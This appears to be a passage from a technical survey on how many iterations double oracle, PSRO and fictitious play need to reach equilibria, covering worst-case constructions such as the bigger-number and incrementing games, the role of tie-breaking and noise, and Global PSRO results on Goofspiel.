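The same holds with the players reversed. So while the game is undecided, the machine doesn't have to store the numbers, only whether they are level so far or which player is one ahead. As soon as either player leads by 2 or more, the game can end with a payoff of 1 to that player. If the players get through all k bits, the payoff is 0 if they are level and 2 to the leader if one of them is one ahead.

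For example, suppose the first player has chosen 4 (100) and the second 3 (011):

| Bits read | First player's number so far | Second player's number so far | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 (2) | 01 (1) | 1 |
| 3 | 100 (4) | 011 (3) | 1 |

The first player wins by exactly one and receives 2. If the first player had chosen 6 (110), the difference would have reached 2 after the second bit, and the game would have ended there with a payoff of 1.

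Before the first bit there is one state, and before each later bit there are three. With five endings, for payoffs of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the total is

1 + 3(k − 1) + 5 = 3k + 3 states.

For k = 20, the game has 63 states and 1,048,576 policies per player. Increasing k from 20 to 30 adds 30 states and multiplies the number of iterations by 1,024. A full game tree would also grow in proportion to 2ᵏ, so the example does not show that double oracle needs exponentially many iterations relative to the size of the tree.

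The run takes a long time only because the algorithm needs so many iterations, each of which is easy to compute. When both players start with 0, each response is to a single known string, and the oracle can find the best reply quickly by working backwards through at most three states per round. The game's solution, playing 1 in every round, is also simple.

### No tie-breaking rule can help

In the run from 0, each metagame has only one equilibrium, and each equilibrium has only one best response. A different rule for choosing among equilibria or best responses would therefore not change the run.

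Theorem 3.2 states that this uniqueness holds in every iteration, but it can fail if the players start with different numbers. In a game with eight numbers, suppose the row player starts with 3 and the column player with 0. After two iterations, the row player has 1, 3 and 5, and the column player has 0, 2 and 4. In the equilibrium of this metagame, the column player chooses 0 with probability 0.75, 2 with 0.2 and 4 with 0.05. The numbers 1, 3 and 5 each earn the row player 1.05, and no other number earns more, so the row player has three best responses.

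The lower bound holds whichever best response the oracle returns, because the proof shows that every best response is at most one higher than the highest number so far. It also holds if the players take turns, because one oracle call can still raise the highest number by at most one. A run that starts at 0 therefore needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 calls on any schedule.

### Why the players must not see the state

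The game with 3k + 3 states matches the bigger-number game only if every policy is a fixed string of bits. Zhang and Sandholm ensure this by giving the players the same observation in every state, so the players learn nothing about who is ahead. If the players could see the state, they could choose the next bit based on whether they were level, ahead or behind, and a policy would no longer correspond to a single number.

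Ties would then appear even in the run from 0. With three bits there are seven undecided states, so even a policy that looks only at the current state has to choose seven bits, one for each. Against an opponent who always plays 3 (011), a best response plays 1, then 0, then 0, and passes through only three of these states. The other four bits don't affect the payoff against this opponent, so 2⁴ = 16 policies tie as best responses. These policies can do differently against other opponents. For example, one of them plays 1 whenever the players are level, so it ties with an opponent who plays 7, whereas the fixed number 4 loses to 7. A lucky choice among the 16 could add a policy that is much more useful later.

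The guessing game does not have this problem. Each round has only one undecided state, so players who see it learn only that all the bits so far have matched. Zhang and Sandholm's Theorem 3.3 uses a game with the same property and a small equilibrium, but its exponential lower bound requires the worst possible choice among tied best responses.

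## Do the lower bounds depend on how ties are broken and on the kind of game?

In the bigger-number game, double oracle needs exponentially many iterations under any tie-breaking rule, but only if the players cannot see the state. Many games are simpler because both players see the state or the states form a tree. If such a game is zero-sum, other methods solve it in polynomial time, so an exponentially long run would show a weakness of double oracle, not that the game is hard.

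Zhang and Sandholm constructed slow examples of both kinds. However, most of their proofs for these games assume adversarial choices, meaning that wherever the algorithm leaves a choice open, the solver or the oracle makes the one that prolongs the run. Their five results are:

| Theorem | Class of game | Smallest equilibrium support | Starting policies | Meta-Nash equilibria | Best responses | Accepted error must be below |
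|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Zero-sum, state visible | Exponential in k | Any | Any | Any | An exponentially small number |
| 3.2 | Zero-sum | 1 | Random | Any | Any | A constant |
| 3.3 | Zero-sum, state visible | 1 | Random | Any | Adversarial | A constant |
| 3.4 | Tree, not zero-sum | 1 | Adversarial | Adversarial | Any | A multiple of 1/k |
| 3.5 | Zero-sum, state visible, tree | 2 | Adversarial | Adversarial | Adversarial | A multiple of 1/k |

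"Any" means the bound holds for every choice. The number of states is proportional to k, except in Theorem 3.4, where it is polynomial in k.

### When both players see the state

Theorem 3.3 uses the weak bigger-number game. The players again choose from 0 to n − 1, but the higher number wins 1 whatever the margin. Without the larger prize for winning by one, the first bit in which the numbers differ decides the result. With n = 2ᵏ, the game therefore needs only k + 3 states: one undecided state for each of the k rounds and three endings. As in the guessing game, the players learn nothing useful from seeing the state, so a policy is still a string of k bits.

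The only equilibrium is again for both players to choose n − 1, but the best responses now tie, because every number above M, the highest number in the opponent's mixture, always wins. An adversarial oracle returns M + 1, so the highest number in either population rises by at most one per iteration, and a run from 0 takes 2ᵏ iterations. An oracle that returns the highest of the tied numbers ends the same run at iteration 2.

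Zhang and Sandholm state the theorem for any accepted error ε below 2, but their definition limits each player's gain separately, so the threshold should be 1. When both players choose 0, each can gain only 1 by switching, so with ε = 1 the algorithm would stop at the first iteration. The figure of 2 is the sum of the two gains. Dziwoki and Horčík (2026) study the same game in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games* and use a threshold of 1.

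Two other details of the theorem need correcting, though neither affects the exponential growth. The method takes 2ᵏ − 1 iterations when it starts from 0, not from a random start as stated in the theorem. A random start takes about a third as many on average. Dziwoki and Horčík also show that a metagame has a unique equilibrium only when both players have the same highest number, not in every case as the theorem claims. When these numbers differ, the player with the lower one loses with every strategy they have, so any mixture of these strategies can be part of an equilibrium.

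The slow run also depends on how the oracle searches. Dziwoki and Horčík point out that value iteration can remove ties, because it picks the best bit in every state, including states that play never reaches. Suppose there are four bits and the opponent always plays 7 (0111). Every number from 8 to 15 wins at the first bit, so an adversarial oracle can return 8 (1000). Value iteration returns 15 (1111), because a player still level in any later round would lose by choosing 0.

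Against an opponent who plays 0 (0000), even value iteration leaves some ties, because the player can win in any round. If value iteration always breaks these ties in favour of 0, a run from 0 adds only 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. It ends at iteration 5, compared with iteration 16 for the adversarial oracle. With 20 bits, the same pattern gives 21 iterations instead of 1,048,576.

### Breaking the ties at random

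An oracle that chooses at random among the tied responses is also fast. Dziwoki and Horčík prove that the expected number of iterations is at most 1 + 4 ln n, which is about 56 for k = 20. If the opponent plays M, a random number above M lies on average about halfway between M and the top, so the distance to the top halves, on average, each time the player who is behind responds.

They produce the random choice by adding random noise to the payoff of each pure strategy before the oracle picks the highest. In the weak bigger-number game, a win has payoff 1 and a draw has payoff 0. Noise between −1/2 and 1/2 cannot lift a draw above a win, so it only breaks ties when the opponent plays a single number.

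Larger noise can make the oracle pass over the true best response. Dziwoki and Horčík prove that, with noise between −1 and 1, the algorithm also solves the original bigger-number game in an expected number of iterations proportional to ln n. The noise sometimes outweighs the larger prize for winning by one, so the oracle can return a much higher number. Theorem 3.2 still holds because it covers only oracles that return a true best response.

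Adding noise to every pure strategy is impractical when there are 2ᵏ of them, so the researchers also tried adding it to the payoffs of the game's endings. If each round of the weak bigger-number game has its own winning and losing ending, this takes only 2k + 1 random numbers. Some ties remain, because strategies that lead to the same ending receive the same noise. In the experiments, this version needed more iterations than noise on every strategy but far fewer than ordinary double oracle. But the comparison is biased towards noise, because every run started from the worst possible number and the program broke remaining ties by choosing the lowest number.

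Noise also reduced the number of iterations in Colonel Blotto and in a route-planning game where an opponent multiplies the cost of one road by ten. In matrix games with random payoffs it didn't help, and large noise sometimes slowed the algorithm. Dziwoki and Horčík suggest this is because best responses in such games are already effectively random.

### A tree that is not zero-sum

A tree cannot merge histories, so it would need exponentially many nodes to compare two numbers bit by bit. For Theorem 3.4, Zhang and Sandholm designed a game that compares the numbers by checking a single bit.

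They call it the incrementing game. If both players choose the same number, both get 0. If one player's number is exactly one higher, that player gets a small prize α and the other loses a larger amount β. For any other pair of numbers, both players lose something.

Suppose each player has the numbers from 0 to t. If both play t, each gets 0, and switching to a lower number would lose, so this is a meta-Nash equilibrium. In the full game, t + 1 earns α against t and no other number earns more than 0, so both oracles return t + 1. If both players start with 0, the algorithm adds the numbers one at a time up to 2ᵏ − 1, where the full game has an equilibrium.

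The theorem assumes that the solver picks this equilibrium in every metagame, even if there are others. This choice is natural because it gives the players the highest total payoff of any equilibrium. The total is 0 when both players choose t and negative whenever they choose different numbers. A solver designed to pick the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would therefore produce the slow run.

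Zhang and Sandholm build the tree from how a binary number changes when it increases by one. For example, 27 and 28 are 011011 and 011100 in six bits. The final run of equal bits changes from 11 to 00, the bit before it changes from 0 to 1, and the first three bits stay the same. In the game, each player first gives the final run of their number. If these are 11 and 00, the numbers can differ by one only if their first three bits agree. A chance move then picks one of these three positions at random, and both players learn which one it is and give their bits there.

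The player with the higher number receives 1/(2k) if the two bits match and loses 1 if they differ. The other player loses 1 either way. If the numbers' remaining bits differ in even one position, there is at least a 1/k chance that the difference is revealed, so the average penalty outweighs the prize. Separate rules cover the other combinations of final runs. Each play has only two rounds of choices and one random draw, which keeps the number of nodes polynomial in k.

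A player gains only 1/(2k) at each step. The theorem's threshold is 1/k because it again adds the two players' gains. For k = 20 the gain is 0.025, so a user who accepts an error of 0.03 can stop at the first iteration. But the required error shrinks much more slowly here than in the guessing game.

### A zero-sum tree

Theorem 3.5 covers the simplest class of games, but its proof works only if every choice is adversarial. The game begins in one of k states, each with probability 1/k. Both players see the state and simultaneously choose 0 or 1, and the loser pays the winner 1. State 1 is matching pennies, where player 1 wins if the bits match and player 2 wins if they differ. In every other state, player 2 wins only if player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1.

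The game is easy to solve one state at a time. In state 1, both players choose at random, which gives an average payoff of 0. In the other states, player 1 always wins by choosing 1. The value to player 1 is therefore 1 − 1/k. Each player needs only two policies in the equilibrium mixture.

Double oracle does not treat the states separately. A policy chooses one bit for each state, so there are 2ᵏ policies, and we can write each as a binary number with the bit for state 1 first. Player 1 starts with 11…1 and player 2 with 00…0.

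The proof shows that the following pattern can last for the first 2ᵏ⁻¹ iterations. At iteration t, player 1's strategies are 11…1 and the numbers from 0 to t − 2 (only 11…1 at iteration 1), and player 2's are the numbers from 0 to t − 1. The solver picks the equilibrium in which player 1 plays 11…1 and player 2 plays t − 1.

1. **This is a meta-Nash equilibrium.** Player 1 loses in state 1 and wins in all the others, for a payoff of 1 − 2/k. Player 2 can beat 11…1 only in state 1, so player 2 cannot do better. Player 1 could do better only by winning in every state. That takes a policy with 0 in state 1 and 1 wherever t − 1 has a 1. Any such number is at least t − 1, and player 1 doesn't have one yet.
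2. **Player 1 can add t − 1.** If both players play t − 1, their bits match in every state, so player 1 always wins. The payoff rises to 1, a gain of 2/k.
3. **Player 2 can add t.** Against 11…1, all policies with 0 in state 1 are equally good. As long as t is below 2ᵏ⁻¹, it is one of these policies. Adding it gains player 2 nothing, but the oracle may return it because it is a best response.

After these additions, the populations fit the same pattern for iteration t + 1. Exploitability is 2/k throughout. With k = 20, it stays at 0.1 for at least 524,288 iterations.

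For k = 3, a complete run looks like this:

| Iteration | Player 1's policies | Player 2's policies | Equilibrium (player 1; player 2) | Player 1 adds (gain) | Player 2 adds (gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 000 | 111; 000 | 000 (2/3) | 001 (0) |
| 2 | 111, 000 | 000, 001 | 111; 001 | 001 (2/3) | 010 (0) |
| 3 | 111, 000, 001 | 000 to 010 | 111; 010 | 010 (2/3) | 011 (0) |
| 4 | 111, 000 to 010 | 000 to 011 | 111; 011 | 011 (2/3) | Nothing new (0) |
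| 5 | 111, 000 to 011 | 000 to 011 | 011; 000 | Nothing new (0) | 100 (2/3) |
| 6 | 111, 000 to 011 | 000 to 100 | Half 111, half 011; half 000, half 100 | Nothing new (0) | Nothing new (0) |

In iteration 1, player 1 loses in matching pennies and wins in the other two states, for an average of (−1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3. It would win in all three by switching to 000, a gain of 2/3. The theorem covers the first four iterations. In the fifth, player 1 has 011 and wins in all three states, but player 2 can gain 2/3 by switching to 1 in matching pennies. Exploitability therefore stays at 2/3 for five iterations, and the run ends at the sixth.

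Reporting a different mixture would not remove the problem. During the slow part of the run, all of player 2's policies have 0 in state 1. The policy 011…1 beats any mixture of them in every state, so player 1 can earn 1 against any of these mixtures. But player 1's mixture cannot guarantee more than the game's value, 1 − 1/k. The two players' gains therefore total at least 1/k, so population exploitability is at least 1/(2k).

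A different tie-breaking rule removes it. If both oracles break ties in favour of 1, player 1 first adds 011…1. Player 2 adds 11…1 in the next iteration, and the run ends at iteration 3 regardless of the number of states.

### Ignoring responses that gain too little

In the slow run above, player 2 keeps adding policies that gain nothing. Zhang and Sandholm therefore consider α-double oracle, which adds a best response only if it improves the player's payoff by at least α. They take the idea from work on potential games, which roughly resemble games where all players have the same payoff. There, other researchers had found that it sometimes helps to let players switch only for a large enough gain. (This α is a threshold set by the user and has nothing to do with the prize in the incrementing game.)

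The threshold α must be above 0 and no larger than the accepted error ε. If neither player's response gains at least α, then neither player can gain that much, so the current pair of strategies is accurate enough.

The proof of Theorem 3.5 fails for any positive α. Suppose k = 3, α is small and player 1 still adds 000 first. Player 2 now adds nothing, so the next metagame has 111 and 000 for player 1 but only 000 for player 2. Player 1 does better with 000, which wins in every state. Player 2's only best response to 000 is 111, which also wins in every state. In the third metagame both players mix 111 and 000, and the only best response for each is 011. The run ends at iteration 4, and the same steps apply for any larger number of states if α is small enough.

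The other four lower bounds still hold. In both bigger-number games, the oracle never returns a number more than one above the current highest, so leaving out some responses cannot make the highest number rise faster. In the incrementing game, every step gains 1/(2k). A threshold above 1/(2k) would skip these steps, but it would also require accepting an error so large that the algorithm could stop immediately.

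In the guessing game, the lower bound applies only when the accepted error is tiny. Since α cannot exceed that error, the algorithm still has to add nearly all the strings.

### What nobody has proved

Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether double oracle can take exponentially many iterations on a tree if any of the adversarial assumptions is removed. For instance, no theorem covers a zero-sum tree where the oracle chooses at random among tied best responses. The run that ended at iteration 3 shows only that their example can be easy under a different rule.

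They also ask whether the algorithm can be slow in a game where both players see the state and the best responses are not adversarial. The guessing game is such a game, but the algorithm is slow on it only if the user demands exponentially small error. The weak bigger-number game is not an example when ties are broken at random, since Dziwoki and Horčík proved that the algorithm is then fast. They did not analyse either of the tree games.

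Tie-breaking is known to affect how fast fictitious play converges. Zhang and Sandholm cite results on games with diagonal payoff matrices, where every payoff is 0 unless both players choose the same option. In these games, fictitious play converges in polynomial time if it breaks ties consistently, but not if an adversary breaks them.

It is also unknown whether a simple change to double oracle would guarantee a polynomial number of iterations, at least on zero-sum trees. Zhang and Sandholm suggest α-double oracle as a candidate but prove no upper bound for it. Another candidate is adding noise to the payoffs. Dziwoki and Horčík leave open whether the expected number of iterations is then always logarithmic in the number of pure strategies, which would make it proportional to k for a game with 2ᵏ policies.

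As Dziwoki and Horčík recount, Hazan and Koren proved in 2016 that any algorithm based on ordinary best-response oracles, even a randomized one, needs at least on the order of √n/(log n)³ iterations on some matrix games with n pure strategies. With n = 2ᵏ, this is still exponential in k. So α-double oracle cannot be fast on every matrix game, but it might be fast on a narrower class such as zero-sum trees. Adding noise avoids this limit because it makes the oracle more powerful.

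Other work from 2026 leaves these questions open. Zhang and colleagues call bounding the number of iterations in general games "challenging". Wang and colleagues prove a convergence rate for their own variant under a condition on the cost of adding strategies. However, this rate applies only to exploitability against strategies already found, and it worsens as their number grows, so it does not rule out an exponentially long run.

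## Would responding to a different mixture avoid the slow cases?

In the slow runs described so far, each player responds to a meta-Nash equilibrium. PSRO lets the user choose a different mixture, such as equal probability on every policy found so far. A better choice can make some runs far shorter, but Zhang and colleagues proved that every rule that chooses the mixture from the metagame alone is still slow on some games. These rules include Nash, uniform, AlphaRank and projected replicator dynamics.

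### A bad game for every solver

Their Theorem 3.2 concerns symmetric zero-sum games, where both players have the same N pure strategies and can share one population. It assumes exact payoffs and exact best responses. For any N, any starting strategy and any solver that uses only the metagame's payoffs, there is a game on which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding all the other N − 1 strategies.

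Zhang and colleagues build the game step by step, in reply to the solver's choices. They can do this because the solver sees only the strategies found so far, so its next mixture cannot depend on payoffs they have not yet fixed. When the solver returns a mixture, they add a strategy with these properties:

- It is the best response to the current mixture.
- It is not a best response to any earlier mixture, so the earlier part of the run stays the same.
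- It beats every earlier strategy.

The last strategy beats all the others, so the only equilibrium is for both players to choose it. PSRO cannot find it early, because it is a best response only to the final mixture.

The new strategy's payoffs can be simple. Let e be the most that any existing strategy earns against the current mixture, and let r be the lowest payoff that any earlier best response earned against the mixture it answered. If e is less than r, the new strategy can beat every existing strategy by the same amount, halfway between e and r. It then earns more than e against the current mixture and less than r against each earlier one. If e is at least r, an existing strategy serves as the response and the population does not grow. A solver that keeps causing this never reaches an equilibrium. For example, a solver that always returns the starting strategy gets the same response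 every time.

With a Nash solver, the first payoff is 1 and the halfway rule makes the later ones 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Exploitability also halves at each iteration, so a user who accepts an error of 0.01 can stop at the eighth iteration, even if N is a million. Theorem 3.2 therefore has little bearing on approximate equilibria, and its bound is only linear in N.

The bigger-number game is harder in both respects, because Zhang and Sandholm's description of its 2ᵏ strategies grows only in proportion to k, and their bound holds for any accepted error below a constant. A best response in this game is never more than one above the highest number found so far, so a run that starts from 0 must add every number, whatever mixture the solver uses, even one computed from the full game.

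### Games where another mixture helps

In other games, the solver causes the slowness. One example is the bigger-number game with the numbers 0 to 99, modified so that 99 wins 1.5 from every other number. Both players start with 0. A Nash solver always returns the highest number found so far, t. The number t + 1 earns 2 against t, while 99 earns only 1.5, so PSRO adds the numbers one at a time and needs 99 responses to reach the highest number.

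Suppose PSRO has found 0, 1 and 2, and the solver gives each probability 1/3. Against this mixture, 99 still earns 1.5. The number 3 earns (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3, and every other number earns at most 1. PSRO therefore finds 99 with its third response.

The metagame alone is not enough to identify this mixture as useful, because the payoffs between 0, 1 and 2 are the same as in the ordinary bigger-number game, where the best response to the same mixture is 3.

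Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 makes the general point. Take any solver covered by Theorem 3.2 and any odd number S up to N. There is a game with an equilibrium of support S on which this solver is as slow as before, while another solver needs at most S + 2 iterations, or N − 1 if that is smaller. They count each added strategy as one iteration. With N = 100 and S = 3, the other solver needs at most 5 iterations instead of 99. (S is odd because symmetric zero-sum games have equilibria of odd support unless their payoffs happen to coincide in special ways.)

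To prove this, Zhang and colleagues replace the single winning strategy with a group of S strategies that together form the equilibrium. Each has slightly different payoffs against three early strategies, so responding to S slightly different mixtures of those three finds a different member of the group each time. The faster solver uses two responses to complete the early three and S more to find the whole group. But it must know the payoffs of strategies that PSRO has not yet found, so it is useful for the proof but is not a practical method.

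### Testing several responses before adding one

Global PSRO, the practical method in the same paper, tries several mixtures and checks which response improves the population most. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose K mixtures over the population. One comes from an ordinary solver, such as a Nash solver, and the program draws the other K − 1 at random from all possible mixtures.
2. Train a response to each mixture.
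3. For each response, estimate what the population exploitability would be if that response joined the population.
4. Add the response with the lowest estimate. Also add the opponent trained in step 3 against the least exploitable mixture of the enlarged population.

The second addition in step 4 is the one Anytime PSRO would make from the enlarged population.

Sampling random mixtures is a reasonable way to search because many mixtures share the same best response. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a mixture has only one best response, all sufficiently similar mixtures have the same one. The set of mixtures therefore divides into regions, and one sample from a region is enough to find that region's best response.

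The program trains one network for all K responses and another for all K opponents, and gives each network the relevant mixture as an input. Training K separate policies and K separate opponents would take a lot of computation. The experiments used K = 16. Since the estimates contain errors, a response can appear to help even when the least exploitable mixture hardly uses it. The program raises the estimate for such responses so that it is less likely to choose them.

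Global PSRO always reaches an equilibrium of a finite zero-sum game if it uses exact best responses, the ordinary solver is a Nash solver, and ties between responses go to that solver's response. It cannot stop before reaching one because it can always take the ordinary double oracle step.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on its speed, but only for games built like those in Theorem 3.3. The expected number of added strategies is at most

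2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K − 1)),

or N − 1 if that is smaller. Here c is a lower limit on the chance that one random mixture leads to a given missing equilibrium strategy. The denominator is then the chance that at least one of the K − 1 random mixtures does so, and each round adds up to two strategies. If K is very large and S = 1, the bound is about four.

With K = 16 and S = 3, the bound is about 10 if c = 0.1, but about 405 if c = 0.001, which is too large to be useful in a game with 100 strategies. In the proof, c is the smallest chance over every population that contains the three early strategies, and this can be tiny. For example, if a useful mixture must put at least 90% of its weight on those three, a random mixture over 20 policies does so with a probability of about 1 in 700 trillion.

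Global PSRO is also slow in the bigger-number game. It trains every response against a mixture over the current or enlarged population, so a round can raise the highest number by at most two. With k = 20, a run that starts from 0 needs at least 524,288 rounds. Testing the population after each addition helps only when responding to some mixture produces a much better strategy.

### Results on Goofspiel

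Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on several small games and on Goofspiel with 13 cards. On the large game they had to estimate population exploitability by training opponents for longer than in the main runs. They averaged the two players' gains and repeated each experiment four times. The budget counts moves made in the simulated game:

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
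|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with Nash | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO with AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| PSRO with equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
| PSRO with projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.366 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL with AlphaRank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| PSD-PSRO with equal weights | 0.554 | 0.281 | 0.149 |

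NeuPL stores its whole population in one network, and PSD-PSRO rewards new policies for differing from the old ones. The table shows the version of each with the lowest final value.

The estimates are rough. True population exploitability cannot rise as a population grows, but the estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 to 0.084 between 76.8 and 96 million steps, and the estimate for equal weights rose from 0.200 to 0.254 later in its run. The final difference of 0.147 between Global PSRO and PSRO with Nash is well above these errors.

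Global PSRO adds two policies per round using two training runs, so it trains one policy per run, as ordinary PSRO does. At 2.4 million steps per run, both methods train about 64 policies in the full budget, so the number of policies does not explain Global PSRO's better result. Sharing a network does not explain it either, since NeuPL also shares one and ended at 0.132 or higher.

The researchers then tested the method with parts removed in four smaller games. Performance fell most when the method used only the ordinary solver's mixture and when it picked one of the 16 responses at random. Replacing the estimates of population exploitability with exact values helped only modestly. In Kuhn poker, the smallest game, PSRO with Nash did about as well as Global PSRO or slightly better. The metagame quickly comes to resemble the full game when the game is this small, so the extra tests add little.

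### Equal weights and Karlin's conjecture

Giving every past response equal weight is the oldest alternative to a metagame equilibrium. If the population keeps repeated copies, this is fictitious play. Researchers usually study how fast its exploitability falls with the number of steps t on a fixed matrix, which is a different question from how many strategies a method must find.

In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, fictitious play chooses rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. The average approaches equal thirds, but exploitability after t steps is about 2/(3√t), so reaching 0.01 takes about 4,400 steps. Double oracle has all three gestures by iteration 3 and can then calculate the exact proportions.

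Julia Robinson's 1951 proof that fictitious play converges gives a very slow rate of 1/t^(1/(m + n − 2)) for exploitability in an m × n matrix game. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is 1/√t, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted the strong form of the conjecture in 2014. They used the n × n matrix in which the row player receives 1 if both players choose the same option and 0 otherwise. If an adversary breaks ties, exploitability falls only as 1/t^(1/n). Karlin's rate does hold for this matrix when each player always breaks ties in the same order, so the conjecture might still have been true without an adversary.

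Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a 10 × 10 game in which fictitious play converges slowly even though no ties occur after the first step. The game contains three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors and one extra action, which both players use only at the start. Play stays in one copy for a long time, then moves to the next. The links between the copies cancel earlier progress, so fictitious play behaves on each visit as if it had just started.

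The jth visit lasts about j² steps, up to a constant factor, and raises the highest total payoff of any action by about j. After k visits, the number of steps t is therefore about k³, and the highest total is about k². Exploitability is this total divided by t, which is about 1/k, so it falls roughly like 1/t^(1/3).

Fictitious play can converge even more slowly than this. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, constructed a game for every whole number k ≥ 2 in which exploitability falls like 1/t^(1/k). Each game has (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player, and again no ties occur after the first step. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

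| k | Actions per player | Rate | Increase in steps needed to cut exploitability tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1/t^(1/2) | 100 times |
| 3 | 11 | 1/t^(1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 20 | 1/t^(1/4) | 10,000 times |
| 8 | 76 | 1/t^(1/8) | 100 million times |

Abernethy and colleagues build the games up from rock-paper-scissors. To go from one value of k to the next, they keep the previous game and add 2k + 3 actions. The new actions let play follow the old game for a long stretch, then restore the conditions for another. So no single power of t can serve as a rate for all games. It remains open whether n × n games without adversarial ties can be as slow as 1/t^(1/n), which would roughly match Robinson's bound.

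These games are easy for double oracle. It needs at most 151 iterations on the one with 76 actions, because by then the metagame contains the whole matrix. Fictitious play is slow on them because it sets the proportions of its mixture by counting how often each action has been played. A PSRO user can avoid this problem by training against an equal mixture of the population and solving the metagame at the end, provided the population then contains the right strategies.

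Finding those strategies can also take fictitious play a long time. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) cite a 2010 result by Felix Brandt and colleagues that exponentially many steps can pass before a player first uses an equilibrium action. This can happen in a game with three actions, where B beats A by 1, and C beats both A and B by a tiny amount δ. Both players start with A, then switch to B, the best response. After the opponent has played A once and B m times, B's total payoff against those actions is 1 and C's is δ(m + 1). So C, the equilibrium action, becomes the best response only after about 1/δ steps. If δ = 2⁻³⁰, this takes about a billion steps, although δ can be written in about 30 binary digits. Starting from A, double oracle adds B in its first iteration and C in its second.

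This does not contradict Karlin's conjecture, because the average is close to an equilibrium long before C appears. After 100 steps, the average consists of one A and 99 Bs. B earns 0.01 against this mixture, and C earns δ.

Markakis and Santorinaios try to speed up fictitious play, which normally gives each new response a weight of 1/(t + 1), by choosing the weight that minimizes the sum of the players' gains. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock, the first update gives a mixture of 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper. Paper and scissors are then equally good responses. If the oracle returns paper again, the best weight is 0 and the method is stuck. They therefore require a small minimum weight, and prove that the sum of the gains then falls like 1/t, but with a constant that depends on the game and may be large.

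### What any method with best-response oracles must spend

Changing the solver is only one way to use a best-response oracle. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) studied algorithms that can learn about an N × N game only by querying the payoff of a pair of pure strategies or a best response to a mixture written out as a list. They proved that the fastest such algorithm takes time that grows like √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without best-response oracles, the time grows like N.

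Their hard game resembles the weak bigger-number game with the numbers hidden. Each strategy is a string of d bits, so N = 2ᵈ, and has a secret score. Two strings are neighbours if they differ in one bit. Every string except one, the peak, has a neighbour with a higher score. The row player wins if their string scores at least as high as the column player's, except that if both choose the peak, the result depends on whether its score is even or odd. Both choosing the peak is an equilibrium, so each player needs only one strategy.

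Any string with a high enough score is a best response, so the oracle can choose which one to return. Hazan and Koren have it return the highest-scoring string among those in the opponent's mixture and their neighbours, which makes a best response only one step uphill. David Aldous had shown in 1983 that finding such a peak can take about 2^(d/2) score lookups, even for a randomized algorithm, and Scott Aaronson later improved his bound. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Hazan and Koren's bound holds even for an algorithm that only has to find the game's value to within 1/4 with probability above 2/3.

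The proof counts the strategies that an algorithm lists in its queries rather than the number of queries. In this game, a single query that lists all N strategies with equal probability would return the peak immediately, though the algorithm would need time to write the list. *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (Hadiji, Sachs and colleagues, 2023) is therefore slightly inaccurate in restating the result as a minimum number of best-response queries.

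If PSRO starts with one strategy per player and adds at most one for each player per iteration, naming on the order of √N strategies takes a similar number of iterations. This estimate leaves out large logarithmic factors. For N = 2⁴⁰, √N is about a million, but the exact lower bound divides this by (log N)³, or 40³, which leaves about 16. The result shows how the time grows but does not predict the length of a particular run.

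The matching algorithm adds random guesses to best responses. Hazan and Koren trace the idea to a method for finding peaks. A sample of √N random strings has about a 63% chance of including one of the √N highest, and climbing from there takes fewer than √N steps. Random sampling would also help in the bigger-number game. With k = 20, the highest of 1,024 random numbers is on average about 1,000 below the top, while a single random number is on average about half a million below it.

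In a general game, strategies have no fixed ranking, because the best choice depends on the opponent. Hazan and Koren therefore have each player keep a random sample of about √N strategies and a changing list of "leaders", strategies that were at some point the best response to the opponent's average play. A no-regret algorithm shifts probability between the two groups. After time proportional to √N/ε², again ignoring logarithms, the average of all past play is an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability. The full bound includes a factor of 57,600 and the square of a logarithm, so it too describes how the running time grows and is not a practical estimate.

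The square-root bound is still exponential in k for a game with 2ᵏ strategies and a short description. But a short description makes possible some approaches that Hazan and Koren leave out, and the bound doesn't rule these out. An algorithm might read the rules and find a pattern, as a person can in the bigger-number game. It might also query an oracle with a policy that flips a coin for each bit, which is a short way to write a mixture over all 2ᵏ strings.

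A more informative oracle would also change the number of queries needed. Hadiji and colleagues study an oracle that returns the expected payoff of every pure strategy against a given mixture. About (log N)/ε queries then suffice to find an approximate equilibrium, but finding an exact one can take at least N/2 − 1 queries. In a game with 2ᵏ strategies, however, each answer is a list of 2ᵏ numbers.

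### Small mixtures that are hard to find

The hard game has an equilibrium with one strategy per player, so the square-root bound is not due to equilibria that need many strategies. Every zero-sum game also has an approximate equilibrium with few strategies. Lipton and Young proved this, as did Ingo Althöfer in 1994, and Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta extended the idea in 2003 to games that are not zero-sum. With 2⁴⁰ strategies and an error of 5% of the payoff range, 5,546 strategies are enough for one player's mixture, while √N is about a million.

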